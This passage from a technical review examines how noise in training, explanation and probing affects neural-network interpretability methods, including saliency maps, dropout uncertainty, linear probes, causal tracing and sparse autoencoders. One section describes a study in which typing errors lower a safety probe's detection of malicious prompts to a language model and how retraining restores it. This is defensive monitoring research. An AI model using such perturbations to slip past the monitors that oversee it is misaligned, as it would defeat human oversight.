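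The formula does not apply directly to dropout on the hidden units of a deep network. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) separates two effects in this case. Dropout changes the average training error, as a penalty would. It also makes each training step more random, which has a separate effect similar to that of training on small batches.

### Noise in training, at explanation time, or both

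The gradient penalty suggests that networks trained with noise should have less noisy maps. Smilkov and colleagues compared four conditions on a handwritten-digit network and on Inception: no noise, noise in training, noise at explanation time (SmoothGrad), and both. They judged the maps by eye and found that either kind of noise made them look cleaner, and that using both gave the most coherent maps.

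The maps with training noise describe a different network from the maps without it. The network trained with noise suits SmoothGrad better in one respect, because it has learned from inputs like the noisy copies that SmoothGrad averages over. An ordinary network may respond to those copies erratically.

Smilkov and colleagues also proposed training with an explicit penalty on large partial derivatives, or on large differences between the derivatives of neighbouring pixels. The second penalty would directly reward smooth-looking maps, so clean maps from a network trained with it would be weak evidence that the network had learned to use whole objects.

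### Adversarial training with a smoothing filter

Adversarial training replaces random noise with the most damaging change an attacker can find. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks against attacks of increasing strength. They removed the pixels that each gradient map ranked highest, retrained a classifier, and measured the loss of accuracy. Maps from networks trained against stronger attacks mostly did better on this test, but those networks were less accurate.

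In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combined adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. After the first block of layers, a Gaussian filter averages each activation with its neighbours in a 3-by-3 window. A learned layer mixes the smoothed channels, and the network adds the result to the original activations. The filter's weights follow a fixed Gaussian curve and add no randomness, so the study is evidence about smoothing activations rather than injecting noise.

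The researchers compared networks with ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training plus the filter. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 if a few pixels have nearly everything. For faithfulness they used ROAD, which replaces the highest-scoring pixels with noisy estimates from their surroundings and measures how far performance falls. Relative output stability (ROS) divides the relative change in a map by the change in the network's scores, and takes the worst case over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Despite its name, lower is better. The results for raw gradients were:

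| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | ROS (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | ROS (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
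| | Faithfulness | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | ROS (lower is better) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

When the researchers added Gaussian noise to the images, adversarial training made the maps change less, and the filter reduced the change further. On ROS, the filter beat plain adversarial training in the main comparison for both raw gradients and Integrated Gradients on all three datasets, but ordinary training did better than either form of adversarial training in all six cases. Bhusal and colleagues' claim that smoothing restores stability is therefore too strong for the Gaussian filter. A mean filter, however, did better than ordinary training on ImageNette, with a ROS of 2.52 for raw gradients.

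It is also unclear how much of the damage from adversarial training is real. Suppose a small change to the input alters the maps of two networks by 10%, while the output scores move by 0.5 in the ordinary network and by 0.1 in the robust one. Their ROS values are then 0.2 and 1, although the maps are equally stable. Adversarial training aims to make the output less responsive, which raises ROS even when the maps are no less stable. ROS also divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's value in the map, which inflates the result for sparse maps, where many values are close to zero.

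Compared with plain adversarial training, the filter raised the faithfulness score for raw gradients on every dataset. For Integrated Gradients, it lowered the score on two datasets and left it unchanged on CIFAR-10.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate raw gradient maps from 1 to 5. The average rating for "sufficient information to understand the model's decision" was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with the filter. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the filtered network's map as the most comprehensible.

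The students did not know which network produced each map and could not check a map against its network, so their ratings measure plausibility. One student praised the filtered maps because they matched the object better. The trust ratings call for caution because the students trusted the filtered network's classifications more, even though it was about ten percentage points less accurate on both datasets in the survey.

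### Dropout at explanation time

Dropout is normally active only during training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on afterwards and runs the network many times, each time with a different random subset of units. In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) computed an attribution map for each run and reported the spread of scores at every pixel. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, but the procedure works with any attribution method.

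The median map looked almost the same as the standard one. The 5th-percentile map was more cautious, because a pixel is positive there only if it was positive in about 95% of the runs. For a photograph that the classifier VGG-16 labelled "castle", the standard map also highlighted a lamppost, but the 5th-percentile map did not. Bykov and colleagues then replaced the highest-ranked pixels with random values in 300 ImageNet photographs. The class score fell faster when they used the 5th-percentile map's ranking than when they used the standard map's. This is some evidence that the cautious map ranks the most important pixels better.

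*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) calls the 5th-percentile map the intersection and the 95th-percentile map the union. Neither has to match the map from any single run. If half the runs give two pixels the scores (1, 0) and the other half give them (0, 1), the intersection is (0, 0) and the union is (1, 1). A user who sees only the intersection might conclude that neither pixel matters, even though every run relies on one of them.

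The argument for treating the spread across dropout runs as uncertainty is that dropout approximately samples from the networks that remain plausible given the training data. If the approximation is good, the spread measures how much the explanation depends on weights that the data did not determine. The approximation can fail badly in a linear model. With dropout of one half on the inputs, the gradient for a feature with weight w is 0 in half the runs and 2w in the rest. The mean is w and the standard deviation is |w|, so every feature appears 100% uncertain, whether its weight was learned from ten training examples or ten million. In a deep network, the effects of many dropped units partly average out, but the dropout rate still affects the size of the spread.

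The position of the dropout layers also matters. VGG-16 has them only near the output, so every run uses the same convolutional filters, and the resulting maps cannot show uncertainty about those filters.

The spread also does not measure errors that all the runs share, so a constant map has zero spread even if it is wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (2024) summarises the spread as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, and cautions that users should always validate such maps further. The coefficient becomes very large for any pixel whose mean score is close to zero, even if its scores hardly vary.

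*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye, 2024) proposed, as a minimal test, that the spread of explanations should grow when a network has randomised weights or is trained on random labels. On California house prices, only ensembles, which compare separately trained networks, passed consistently. Results for dropout depended on the explanation method.

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye also judged that dropout passed both tests on CIFAR-10, but their evidence there is weaker because they measured how similar the spread maps were before and after randomisation, not whether the spread grew. For Integrated Gradients, the spread map after training with random labels had a similarity of 0.89 to the original, where 1 means identical. In their example with random weights, the spread map became almost blank, which suggests that the spread fell.

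### Whether noise gives cleaner features

Noise might also help people who study a network's units instead of its attribution maps. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, trained networks with one hidden layer to reconstruct clean CIFAR-10 images from noisy ones. As the noise increased, fewer units were active for each image. With enough noise, many units became detectors for edges or small spots, like cells in the visual system.

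They attribute this to how ReLU units respond to noise. A unit that is off passes no noise on unless the noise switches it on. This happens 31% of the time if the unit's input is half a standard deviation of the noise below the threshold, but only 0.1% of the time at three standard deviations. Training therefore pushes units far below the threshold for most images and far above it for the few images they respond to. It also makes their weights more distinct, so that the same noise disturbs fewer units at once. Bishop's gradient penalty alone did not produce sparse units, which is further evidence that the penalty captures only part of what noise does.

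In a small language model with noise added before three of its layers, the share of active units in those layers fell from 17% to 6%, from 18% to 2% and from 30% to 13%. The units stayed sparse after the noise stopped, with no significant loss of performance. But the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier, fell from 82% to 62% on new images, and the network was sparse mainly because many units never responded to anything. When Bricken and colleagues added noise only deeper inside a network, the earlier layers learned to produce very large activations, which made the noise relatively small.

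Sparse units can still be hard to interpret. A unit that responds to cats and to car doors, each present in 1% of images, is active for only about 2% of images. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. The usual explanation is that the network has more features to represent than units. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that noise in the hidden units can also produce polysemantic units, even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. Random starting weights can favour the same unit for two unrelated features, and training can then preserve the overlap.

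Such accidents need not be rare. If each of 100 features starts out strongest in a randomly chosen unit out of 1,000, about five pairs of features will share a unit, although training may separate some of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the mechanism as established in simplified settings and observed in trained models, but it is unclear how often it accounts for polysemantic units in large networks. Bricken and colleagues suggest that training with input noise might reduce polysemanticity, but they measured sparsity and the shapes that units detect, not whether each unit had a single meaning.

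### Redundant units

Dropout can also spread one piece of information over several units. Suppose two hidden units always have the same value, and their output weights must add up to 1. The dropout penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for the weights (1, 0) and ½ for (½, ½). Dropout therefore favours equal weights. An ordinary penalty on squared weights has the same effect, so redundancy doesn't prove that a network was trained with dropout.

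Explanations that switch off one unit and measure the change in output can underestimate the effect of information that several units share. If two units carry the same information and each has a weight of ½, removing either one shows only half of that information's effect. If the output is instead the larger of the two units and both equal 1, removing either one changes nothing, while removing both lowers the output to 0.

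A related problem is self-repair, in which later parts of a network change their behaviour to make up for a removed part. Dropout may strengthen self-repair, since it trains a network to cope with missing units, but self-repair also occurs without it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer from language models trained without dropout and found that another attention layer compensated. Testing units one at a time can therefore mislead even in a network trained without dropout.

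## Probes trained or tested with noise

A probe predicts a property from a network's hidden activations. Training it leaves the network unchanged, so no other part of the network can compensate for a missing unit. Some researchers train the probe on noisy activations to make its direction more stable. Others add noise to activations to find out where information is located or whether the network uses it.

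### Training noise as a ridge penalty

Suppose a probe predicts a number y as w·h, where h holds the activations and both y and h average to zero. Training chooses the weights w that minimise the squared error. Now add fresh noise ε with variance σ² to every unit. As in Bishop's derivation, the terms with a single ε average to zero, which leaves

E[(y − w·(h + ε))²] = E[(y − w·h)²] + σ²‖w‖²

The right-hand side is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on squared weights. Bishop's general result for networks is an approximation for small noise, but Wager and colleagues point out that the match is exact for linear regression. Ridge regression therefore gives the same probe as training on infinitely many noisy copies of the data, so there is little reason to draw the noise. For logistic probes, training with noise and adding the penalty are only approximately equivalent.

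If the activations are uncorrelated, the weight on each one is

wⱼ = cov(hⱼ, y) / (var(hⱼ) + σ²)

Suppose y = a + 10b, where a and b are independent activations with variances of 1 and 0.01, so each accounts for half the variance of y. Their covariances with y are 1 and 0.1. Adding independent noise with variance 0.1 to each activation gives a linear probe weights of 1/1.1 and 0.1/0.11, both about 0.91.

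| Noise variance | Weight on a | Weight on b | Variance of y explained on clean activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 5 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 38% |

The noise is small compared with the spread of a but large compared with the spread of b, so the probe nearly stops using b. When b rises by one standard deviation, y rises by 1, but the probe trained with noise variance 0.1 predicts a rise of only 0.09.

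In return, the weights vary less between training sets. With 100 training examples and random label errors of variance 1, the weight on b has a standard error of 1 without training noise and 0.09 with training noise of variance 0.1. But the weight shrinks by the same factor, so its relative error is still 10%. The direction of w becomes less steady in this example, with a typical angular error of 4° instead of 0.8°. If b is unrelated to y, however, sampling error in its weight typically tilts the probe by 45° without training noise and only about 6° with it. Training noise therefore steadies a probe's direction when the low-variance activations contribute mostly sampling error.

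### When undercounting is a fault

Whether undercounting b is a fault depends on how people use the probe. If the activations will carry noise with variance 0.1 during use, (0.91, 0.91) are the best possible weights. If b predicts y only by accident in the training data, shrinking its weight is an improvement. But if the network relies on b, anyone who reads the weights as a description of the network will miss half of what determines y.

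*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes trained without a penalty favour directions that are unfaithful under intervention, meaning that changing the activations along such a direction does not have the effect the probe implies. In its analysis, least squares weights each principal direction of the activations (the uncorrelated directions ordered by variance) by its covariance with the probed property divided by its variance. A direction with variance 0.0001 and a negligible covariance of 0.001 gets a weight of 10. A ridge penalty with σ² = 0.1 would cut that weight to about 0.01.

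Other studies found real information in low-variance directions. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) trained probes to tell ten languages apart. In the middle layers of several models, including every Qwen3 model tested, a probe restricted to the directions with 98% of the variance did no better than chance, while a probe on the directions with the remaining 2% was at least 99% accurate. The OPT and XGLM models did not show this pattern. *Fresh in memory* (2025) likewise found that low-variance directions carried a signal for how recently a model had learned something.

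Low-variance directions can matter to the network as well as to the probe. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after the third block of layers, but keeping only the highest-variance dimensions ruined the model's predictions. The paper defines a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it. If sensitivity is the squared slope, a and b in the example are equally important, since 1 × 1 equals 0.01 × 100.

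Rescaling the activations can reduce the undercounting. Rescaling each one to variance 1 before training turns b into 10b, so noise with variance 0.1 shrinks both weights by the same 9%. But rescaling single units does not help when the low-variance direction is spread across several of them. Suppose one unit holds (a + b)/√2 and another holds (a − b)/√2. The units have equal variances, so rescaling multiplies both by the same factor, and noise with a tenth of each unit's variance still removes about five sixths of the weight on b.

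### How much steadier the direction becomes

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, tested the ridge penalty on language models. They wanted directions for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change a model's behaviour. Their method rescales the activations, fits a logistic probe and chooses the penalty that gives the best accuracy on held-out data. To measure stability, they refitted each probe 20 times, dropping a random 20% of the examples each time, and averaged the cosine similarity between the resulting directions. Across 18 model-dataset combinations, the median similarity was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. Any two refits shared about 80% of their examples, so directions from entirely separate data would probably agree less.

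The tuned probes were also 3.5 percentage points more accurate on average than those with a fixed penalty. A heavier penalty would not necessarily have been better. As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Gao and colleagues found that this mean-difference direction was steadier on average than the tuned probe's, but 7.2 points less accurate.

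More data can make a probe's direction more stable without shrinking any weights. Concept activation vectors are probe directions that separate examples of a concept, such as stripes, from random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of these vectors falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Random examples are usually easy to get, so a researcher can often halve the variance by doubling N.

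### Changes that do not look like Gaussian noise

There is little direct evidence on whether Gaussian training noise helps probes handle new kinds of data. The closest experiment uses typing errors. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the user's message. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts, but only 85.4% after an average of 3.3 ordinary typing changes per message.

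Training the probe on text with random combinations of such errors raised detection of the altered prompts to 93.8% without reducing it on clean ones. A typing error rotates the activation at the affected word fragment by 43° to 56° on average, but the effect falls below 15% of that within about ten fragments. David and colleagues therefore added a fixed text of about 30 fragments after the message and trained the probe at the end of it, away from the disturbance. This detected 98.7% of the altered prompts, more than training on text with errors did.

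Probes lost far more accuracy on prompts from new sources. When the researchers held out whole datasets, the accuracy of five kinds of probe fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%, even without typing errors. They did not report whether training on typing errors helped in this case, but they expected it to help less.

Small random disturbances are much less of a problem. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) changed the numerical precision and the number of inputs processed together, which alters how a computer rounds activations. Only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts on prompts changed, but when rounding led a model to generate different text, 12.9% of the verdicts on that text changed. The probes were already stable under rounding noise, so training them on more of it would have improved them little.

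A shift in the data can also change which direction carries the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The probes did well when trained and tested on the same kind of task, but often failed on other tasks. The information was still present, but its relationship to the activations had changed. A penalty that gives a steadier estimate of the old direction can't find the new one.

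### Noise as a test of where information sits

In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) used noise to remove information instead of steadying the probe. They wanted to know whether a vector's length or its direction encodes a given property. To remove the direction, they replaced each vector with a random one of the same length. To remove the length, they rescaled each vector to a random length without changing its direction. They trained a new probe after each change, repeated this 50 times, and compared the average scores with those of probes trained on random vectors.

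They tested sentence vectors made by averaging GloVe vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Vectors | Sentence length | Number of the subject (singular or plural) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.948 | 0.811 |
| Random lengths | 0.938 | 0.806 |
| Random directions | 0.548 | 0.500 |
| Both random | 0.500 | 0.499 |

Vector length therefore carries a little information about sentence length and none about whether the subject is singular or plural. Some of this information may come from the averaging, because differences between words cancel more fully in longer sentences and leave a shorter vector.

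Researchers can also use noise to measure how firmly a probe separates two classes. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes to distinguish moral from neutral sentences at 37 stages in the training of OLMo-2 1B, a small language model. He added increasing Gaussian noise to the test activations and recorded the noise level at which accuracy fell below 60%. Probe accuracy levelled off at about 95% by step 4,000, but this noise level later fell from 18.3 to 4.7.

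Most of that fall came from changes in the scale of the activations. For a linear probe, a correctly classified example at distance D from the boundary stays correct with probability Φ(D/σ), where σ is the noise level and Φ is again the Gaussian distribution function. If every example has D = 1, accuracy falls to 60% at a noise level of about 3.9. Multiplying all activations by 8 raises that noise level to about 32 without changing any prediction. Late layers tolerated 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but only about twice as much once Reblitz-Richardson had adjusted for scale. The formula also implies that researchers can learn nothing about a linear probe from Gaussian noise beyond the distances of the clean examples from its boundary.

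### Readable information and control tasks

None of these tests can show that the network uses the information the probe reads. If every later layer ignored the direction that encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, the probe's result could still hold up under noise and retraining, even though removing that direction would not change the output.

The probe may also have learned the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check for this. If the real task is to label each word's part of speech, the control task gives every distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

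On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout raised the linear probe's selectivity to 29.8 but lowered the other probe's to 4.1. Making the hidden layer much smaller raised the second probe's selectivity to 16.6.

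Control accuracy depends on how easily the probe can identify each word from the activations, as well as on how much the probe memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels rule out any contribution from the network. The control task should also match the shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined hidden states from different points in a chain of reasoning, where earlier states more often led to a correct answer. A probe could have used position to predict the labels, so one control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they detected information beyond position, but a control task cannot show whether the network used that information.

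### Causal tracing

Researchers have to intervene in a network to find out what it uses. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this with noise in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using a method called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. They then added Gaussian noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the model's word vectors. This usually spoiled the answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one hidden state to its saved value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovered, that state carried information the network could use.

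Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single layer 15 state at the last part of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at this site came from feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, rather than from attention, which moves information between positions. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject.

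The location depends partly on the noise. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared Gaussian noise with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They restored groups of neighbouring feed-forward layers in the same model. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak largely disappeared with replacement. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

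The two methods also gave different results on a simpler task, completing "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They picked out different attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. Noise made one head appear harmful, although earlier work had found that this head helps by detecting the repeated name. The head's usual attention pattern had largely vanished in the noisy runs. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces activations unlike any the network normally handles, which breaks its usual mechanisms. They call this evidence tentative and do not dismiss the results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak.

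The two methods also remove different information. Noise can destroy everything about the Eiffel Tower, including the fact that it is a landmark. Replacing it with the Colosseum keeps what the two have in common, so restoring a state can reveal only what distinguishes them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) generally recommends replacement and cites this selectivity as an advantage. It lists as a secondary advantage that replacement tends to keep the network closer to its normal activations than ablation does. It also notes that the success of Gaussian corruption depends heavily on the noise level.

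*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still used Gaussian corruption, again at three times the standard deviation, on four models that generate text by filling in masked words. It found an early site dominated by feed-forward layers and a late one dominated by attention, much as in GPT-2 XL. Repeating the test by replacing the subjects instead of adding noise would show how much of that agreement comes from the shared method.

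## Sparse dictionaries trained with noise

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains without labels. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different random seeds learn partly different features. Some researchers add noise to the codes during training, hoping to remove accidental features and keep general ones.

The hope rests on how much information a noisy code can carry. Suppose a feature's clean code μ varies between inputs, and training adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The decoder, which turns the codes back into activations, can then learn at most

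½·log₂(1 + Var(μ)/σ²)

bits per input from that feature. If Var(μ) is 1, the limit is 3.3 bits at σ = 0.1, enough to tell about ten levels apart, and half a bit at σ = 1. Distinctions that depend on small differences in a code would be lost, while broad ones, such as whether a word is a name, would survive. Even if this worked, the result might not be more faithful. As with probes, a direction with little variance can still matter to the network.

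### The variational sparse autoencoder

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the idea by combining an SAE with a variational autoencoder, a model whose codes are random draws. For each feature i, the encoder computes a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ from the activations h. It then draws the code

zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢ·εᵢ, with εᵢ from N(0, 1)

All the randomness is in εᵢ, so training can still adjust μᵢ and σᵢ by following gradients. The model keeps the k codes with the largest absolute values, sets the rest to zero, and reconstructs h as Dz. The selection step is necessary because the penalty alone did not make the codes sparse. Training minimises

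‖h − Dz‖² + β·½·Σᵢ(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²)

The second term, weighted by β, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far each code's distribution is from a standard Gaussian. It penalizes codes that carry information. A feature with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has a divergence of 0, and its code is pure noise. A feature with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a divergence of 3.8, of which 2 comes from the mean and 1.8 from the small standard deviation.

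### A fixed variance adds no noise

The first version of the paper fixed every variance at 1. It reported slightly worse reconstruction than an ordinary SAE and many more dead features, which never activate. A later revision showed that these results did not come from noise, because the released code did no sampling in that configuration. With σ = 1, the penalty reduces to ½‖μ‖², so the model is an ordinary top-k SAE with a penalty on squared codes.

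Baker and Li confirmed this by building such an SAE separately and matching the two implementations one detail at a time, with 13 random seeds for each version. Once everything matched, including the initial weights, the two did not differ significantly on any of four measures. Before that, their explained variance had differed by 3.8 to 16.5 standard deviations, so small implementation choices can look like effects of a new method.

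A squared penalty favours duplicate features, as dropout does, but does not favour general ones. If one feature carries a component of size c, the penalty is proportional to c². If two features with the same direction share the component equally, the penalty is proportional to 2·(c/2)², or half as much. However, each duplicate also takes up one of the k places.

The first version had also found an advantage for variational dictionaries on a benchmark called spurious correlation removal, which switches off the features tied to an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession, and measures how much this corrects a biased classifier. The test may be easier for dictionaries with few working features, so Baker and Li repeated it on one pair of dictionaries after cutting the ordinary one down to the same number of working features. The variational dictionary still scored higher,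 at 0.10 compared with 0.02, but it scored lower on a related benchmark, targeted probe perturbation, at 0.11 compared with 0.19.

Neither result is strong evidence about the features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested both benchmarks on artificial data with known features. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. At the usual setting, scores on the other benchmark had almost no correlation with how well a dictionary's directions matched the true ones. Chanin recommends against using either benchmark.

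### What happens with sampling

For the main experiment, Baker and Li used a one-layer language model, 2,048 features, k = 256 and 13 seeds for each version. The ordinary SAE explained 0.900 of the variance in the activations. With sampling on and β = 0.0001, this fell to 0.329. Removing the penalty raised it only to 0.351, which recovers 3.9% of the drop, so nearly all of the drop comes from the noise.

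The list of active features also became unstable. Baker and Li ran the same token (a word or part of a word) through the SAE twice and measured overlap as the number of features selected both times divided by the number selected at least once. Two random sets of 256 features would share 32 on average, an overlap of 32/480, or 0.067. The measured overlap ranged from 0.075 at the highest noise level to 0.29 at the lowest, so the two passes shared between 36 and 116 of their 256 features.

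For example, suppose features A, B, C and D have perpendicular directions and means of 0.50, 0.31, 0.30 and 0, and k is 2. Without noise, the model keeps A and B, and the squared error is 0.09 because C is missing. Suppose σ is 0.2 and the noise happens to be −0.25, 0.04, −0.10 and −0.40. The codes become 0.25, 0.35, 0.20 and −0.40, so the model keeps B and D. It has dropped the most important feature and added one that was absent, and the error rises to 0.50. Reconstructing nothing would have given an error of 0.44. If the model had added the same noise after the selection, it would have kept A and B, with an error of 0.15.

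D's noise is two standard deviations from zero, which is unusual for a single feature. But in a dictionary with 1,000 silent features, about 46 would receive noise at least that large on each pass.

Baker and Li attribute the instability to noise that is much larger than the gap between codes at the cutoff. In the ordinary SAE, the median gap between the 256th and 257th largest codes was about 0.0001. The smallest noise level their implementation allows is 0.05, about 500 times larger, so chance determines which of the two features is kept.

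The tiny gap explains why the selection changes, but not why reconstruction gets so much worse. Swapping two features with nearly equal codes barely increases the error. In the example, keeping C instead of B raises it from 0.090 to only 0.096. The serious errors come from larger changes in rank, which were common. In one SAE trained at a noise level of 0.22, only 29% of the features selected in a noisy pass were among the top 256 by mean. Another 47% ranked lower, and 24% had a mean of zero and were selected only because of the noise.

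### Fixed numbers and learned thresholds

Baker and Li then varied the initial noise level and compared top-k selection with JumpReLU, which activates a feature whenever its code exceeds that feature's learned threshold. The number of active features can therefore vary, although training pushes it towards a target of 256.

| Noise level σ | Top-k: variance explained | Top-k: overlap | JumpReLU: active features | JumpReLU: variance explained | JumpReLU: overlap |
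|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.90 | 1 | 270 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 122 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 203 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 331 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 268 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 269 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 270 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

With top-k selection, explained variance and overlap rose together as the noise fell, with a correlation of 0.95. Selecting the largest codes across a whole batch of tokens, instead of exactly 256 for each token, did not help. JumpReLU failed differently, with far fewer active features than intended at the two highest noise levels, because noise pushed codes below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At seven noise levels where the number of active features stayed close to the target, less noise improved reconstruction but hardly changed the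 overlap.

This comparison weakens the claim that top-k SAEs reconstruct badly because noise changes which features they select. Noise also makes the strengths of the selected features less accurate, and the correlation cannot separate the two effects. At the lowest noise level, JumpReLU had an overlap of 0.71 and top-k only 0.29, yet they lost almost the same amount of explained variance, 0.14 and 0.15. Inaccurate strengths may therefore account for much of the loss at low noise. Changes in selection probably matter more at higher noise levels, since at σ = 0.14, with similar numbers of active features, top-k lost 0.29 and JumpReLU 0.21. Adding the same noise after the selection would be a more direct test.

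The experiment covers one small model, one layer, one dictionary size and one target k for the number of active features. That target is unusually high, since one feature in eight is active, whereas many SAEs activate fewer than one in a hundred. With a smaller k, the codes near the cutoff would probably be larger and further apart, so the same noise might disturb the selection less. But there would also be more inactive features that the noise could push above the cutoff.

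### Using the noise level as a switch

Other designs use the noise to determine which features are active. *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding* (Fallah and Rozell, 2022) sets a feature's code to zero whenever its noise is smaller in magnitude than a threshold λ. In the main version, the noise has a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than a Gaussian, and the encoder sets its scale b separately for each feature and input. The feature is then active with probability exp(−λ/b), so the encoder makes it more likely to be active by increasing its noise. The probability is 0.7% if b is a fifth of λ and 37% if b equals λ.

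This makes the active features unstable. Fallah and Rozell found that repeated passes over the same image selected different ones. To address this, they drew many noisy codes for each image and trained only on the one with the lowest loss. The features selected in different passes then overlapped more, and the dictionary was more varied, whereas training on the average loss produced several duplicate entries. But on small image patches, their best noisy method had a loss of 194, compared with 101 for a standard method without noise.

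Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, link noise and activity in the opposite way. They start from the variational autoencoder, where a feature not needed for an input has a code close to pure noise. The decoder can suppress this noise only by giving the feature zero weight, which removes the feature for every other input too. An ordinary variational autoencoder therefore tends to use the same features for all inputs. Lu and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each sampled code by 1 − σᵢ before it reaches the decoder.

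In this model, the active features have the least noise. An unneeded feature might have a mean of 0 and a σᵢ of 0.99, so a draw of 0.8 shrinks to 0.008. The feature is then nearly inactive but stays in the dictionary. A needed feature might have a mean of 2 and a σᵢ of 0.05, so a draw of 2.04 shrinks only to 1.94.

On activations from a small language model, this method had a reconstruction error of 39.5 with an average of 22.5 active features. A top-k SAE had an error of 45.1 with 30 active features, and an ordinary variational autoencoder had an error of 48.0 with 88. Reconstruction can therefore be good even with noise in the codes. However, Lu and colleagues did not examine what the features meant, so the result shows that the codes are efficient but not that they explain the network better.

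They also proved that, in a simplified setting where the feature directions are known in advance, an ordinary SAE's loss for a d-dimensional input can have 2ᵈ local minima, points where training can get stuck, while their model's loss has only one. Fewer minima should make training runs agree more often, but the theorem doesn't show that the learned dictionaries are more stable, because it takes the feature directions as given and separate SAE runs disagree about those directions.

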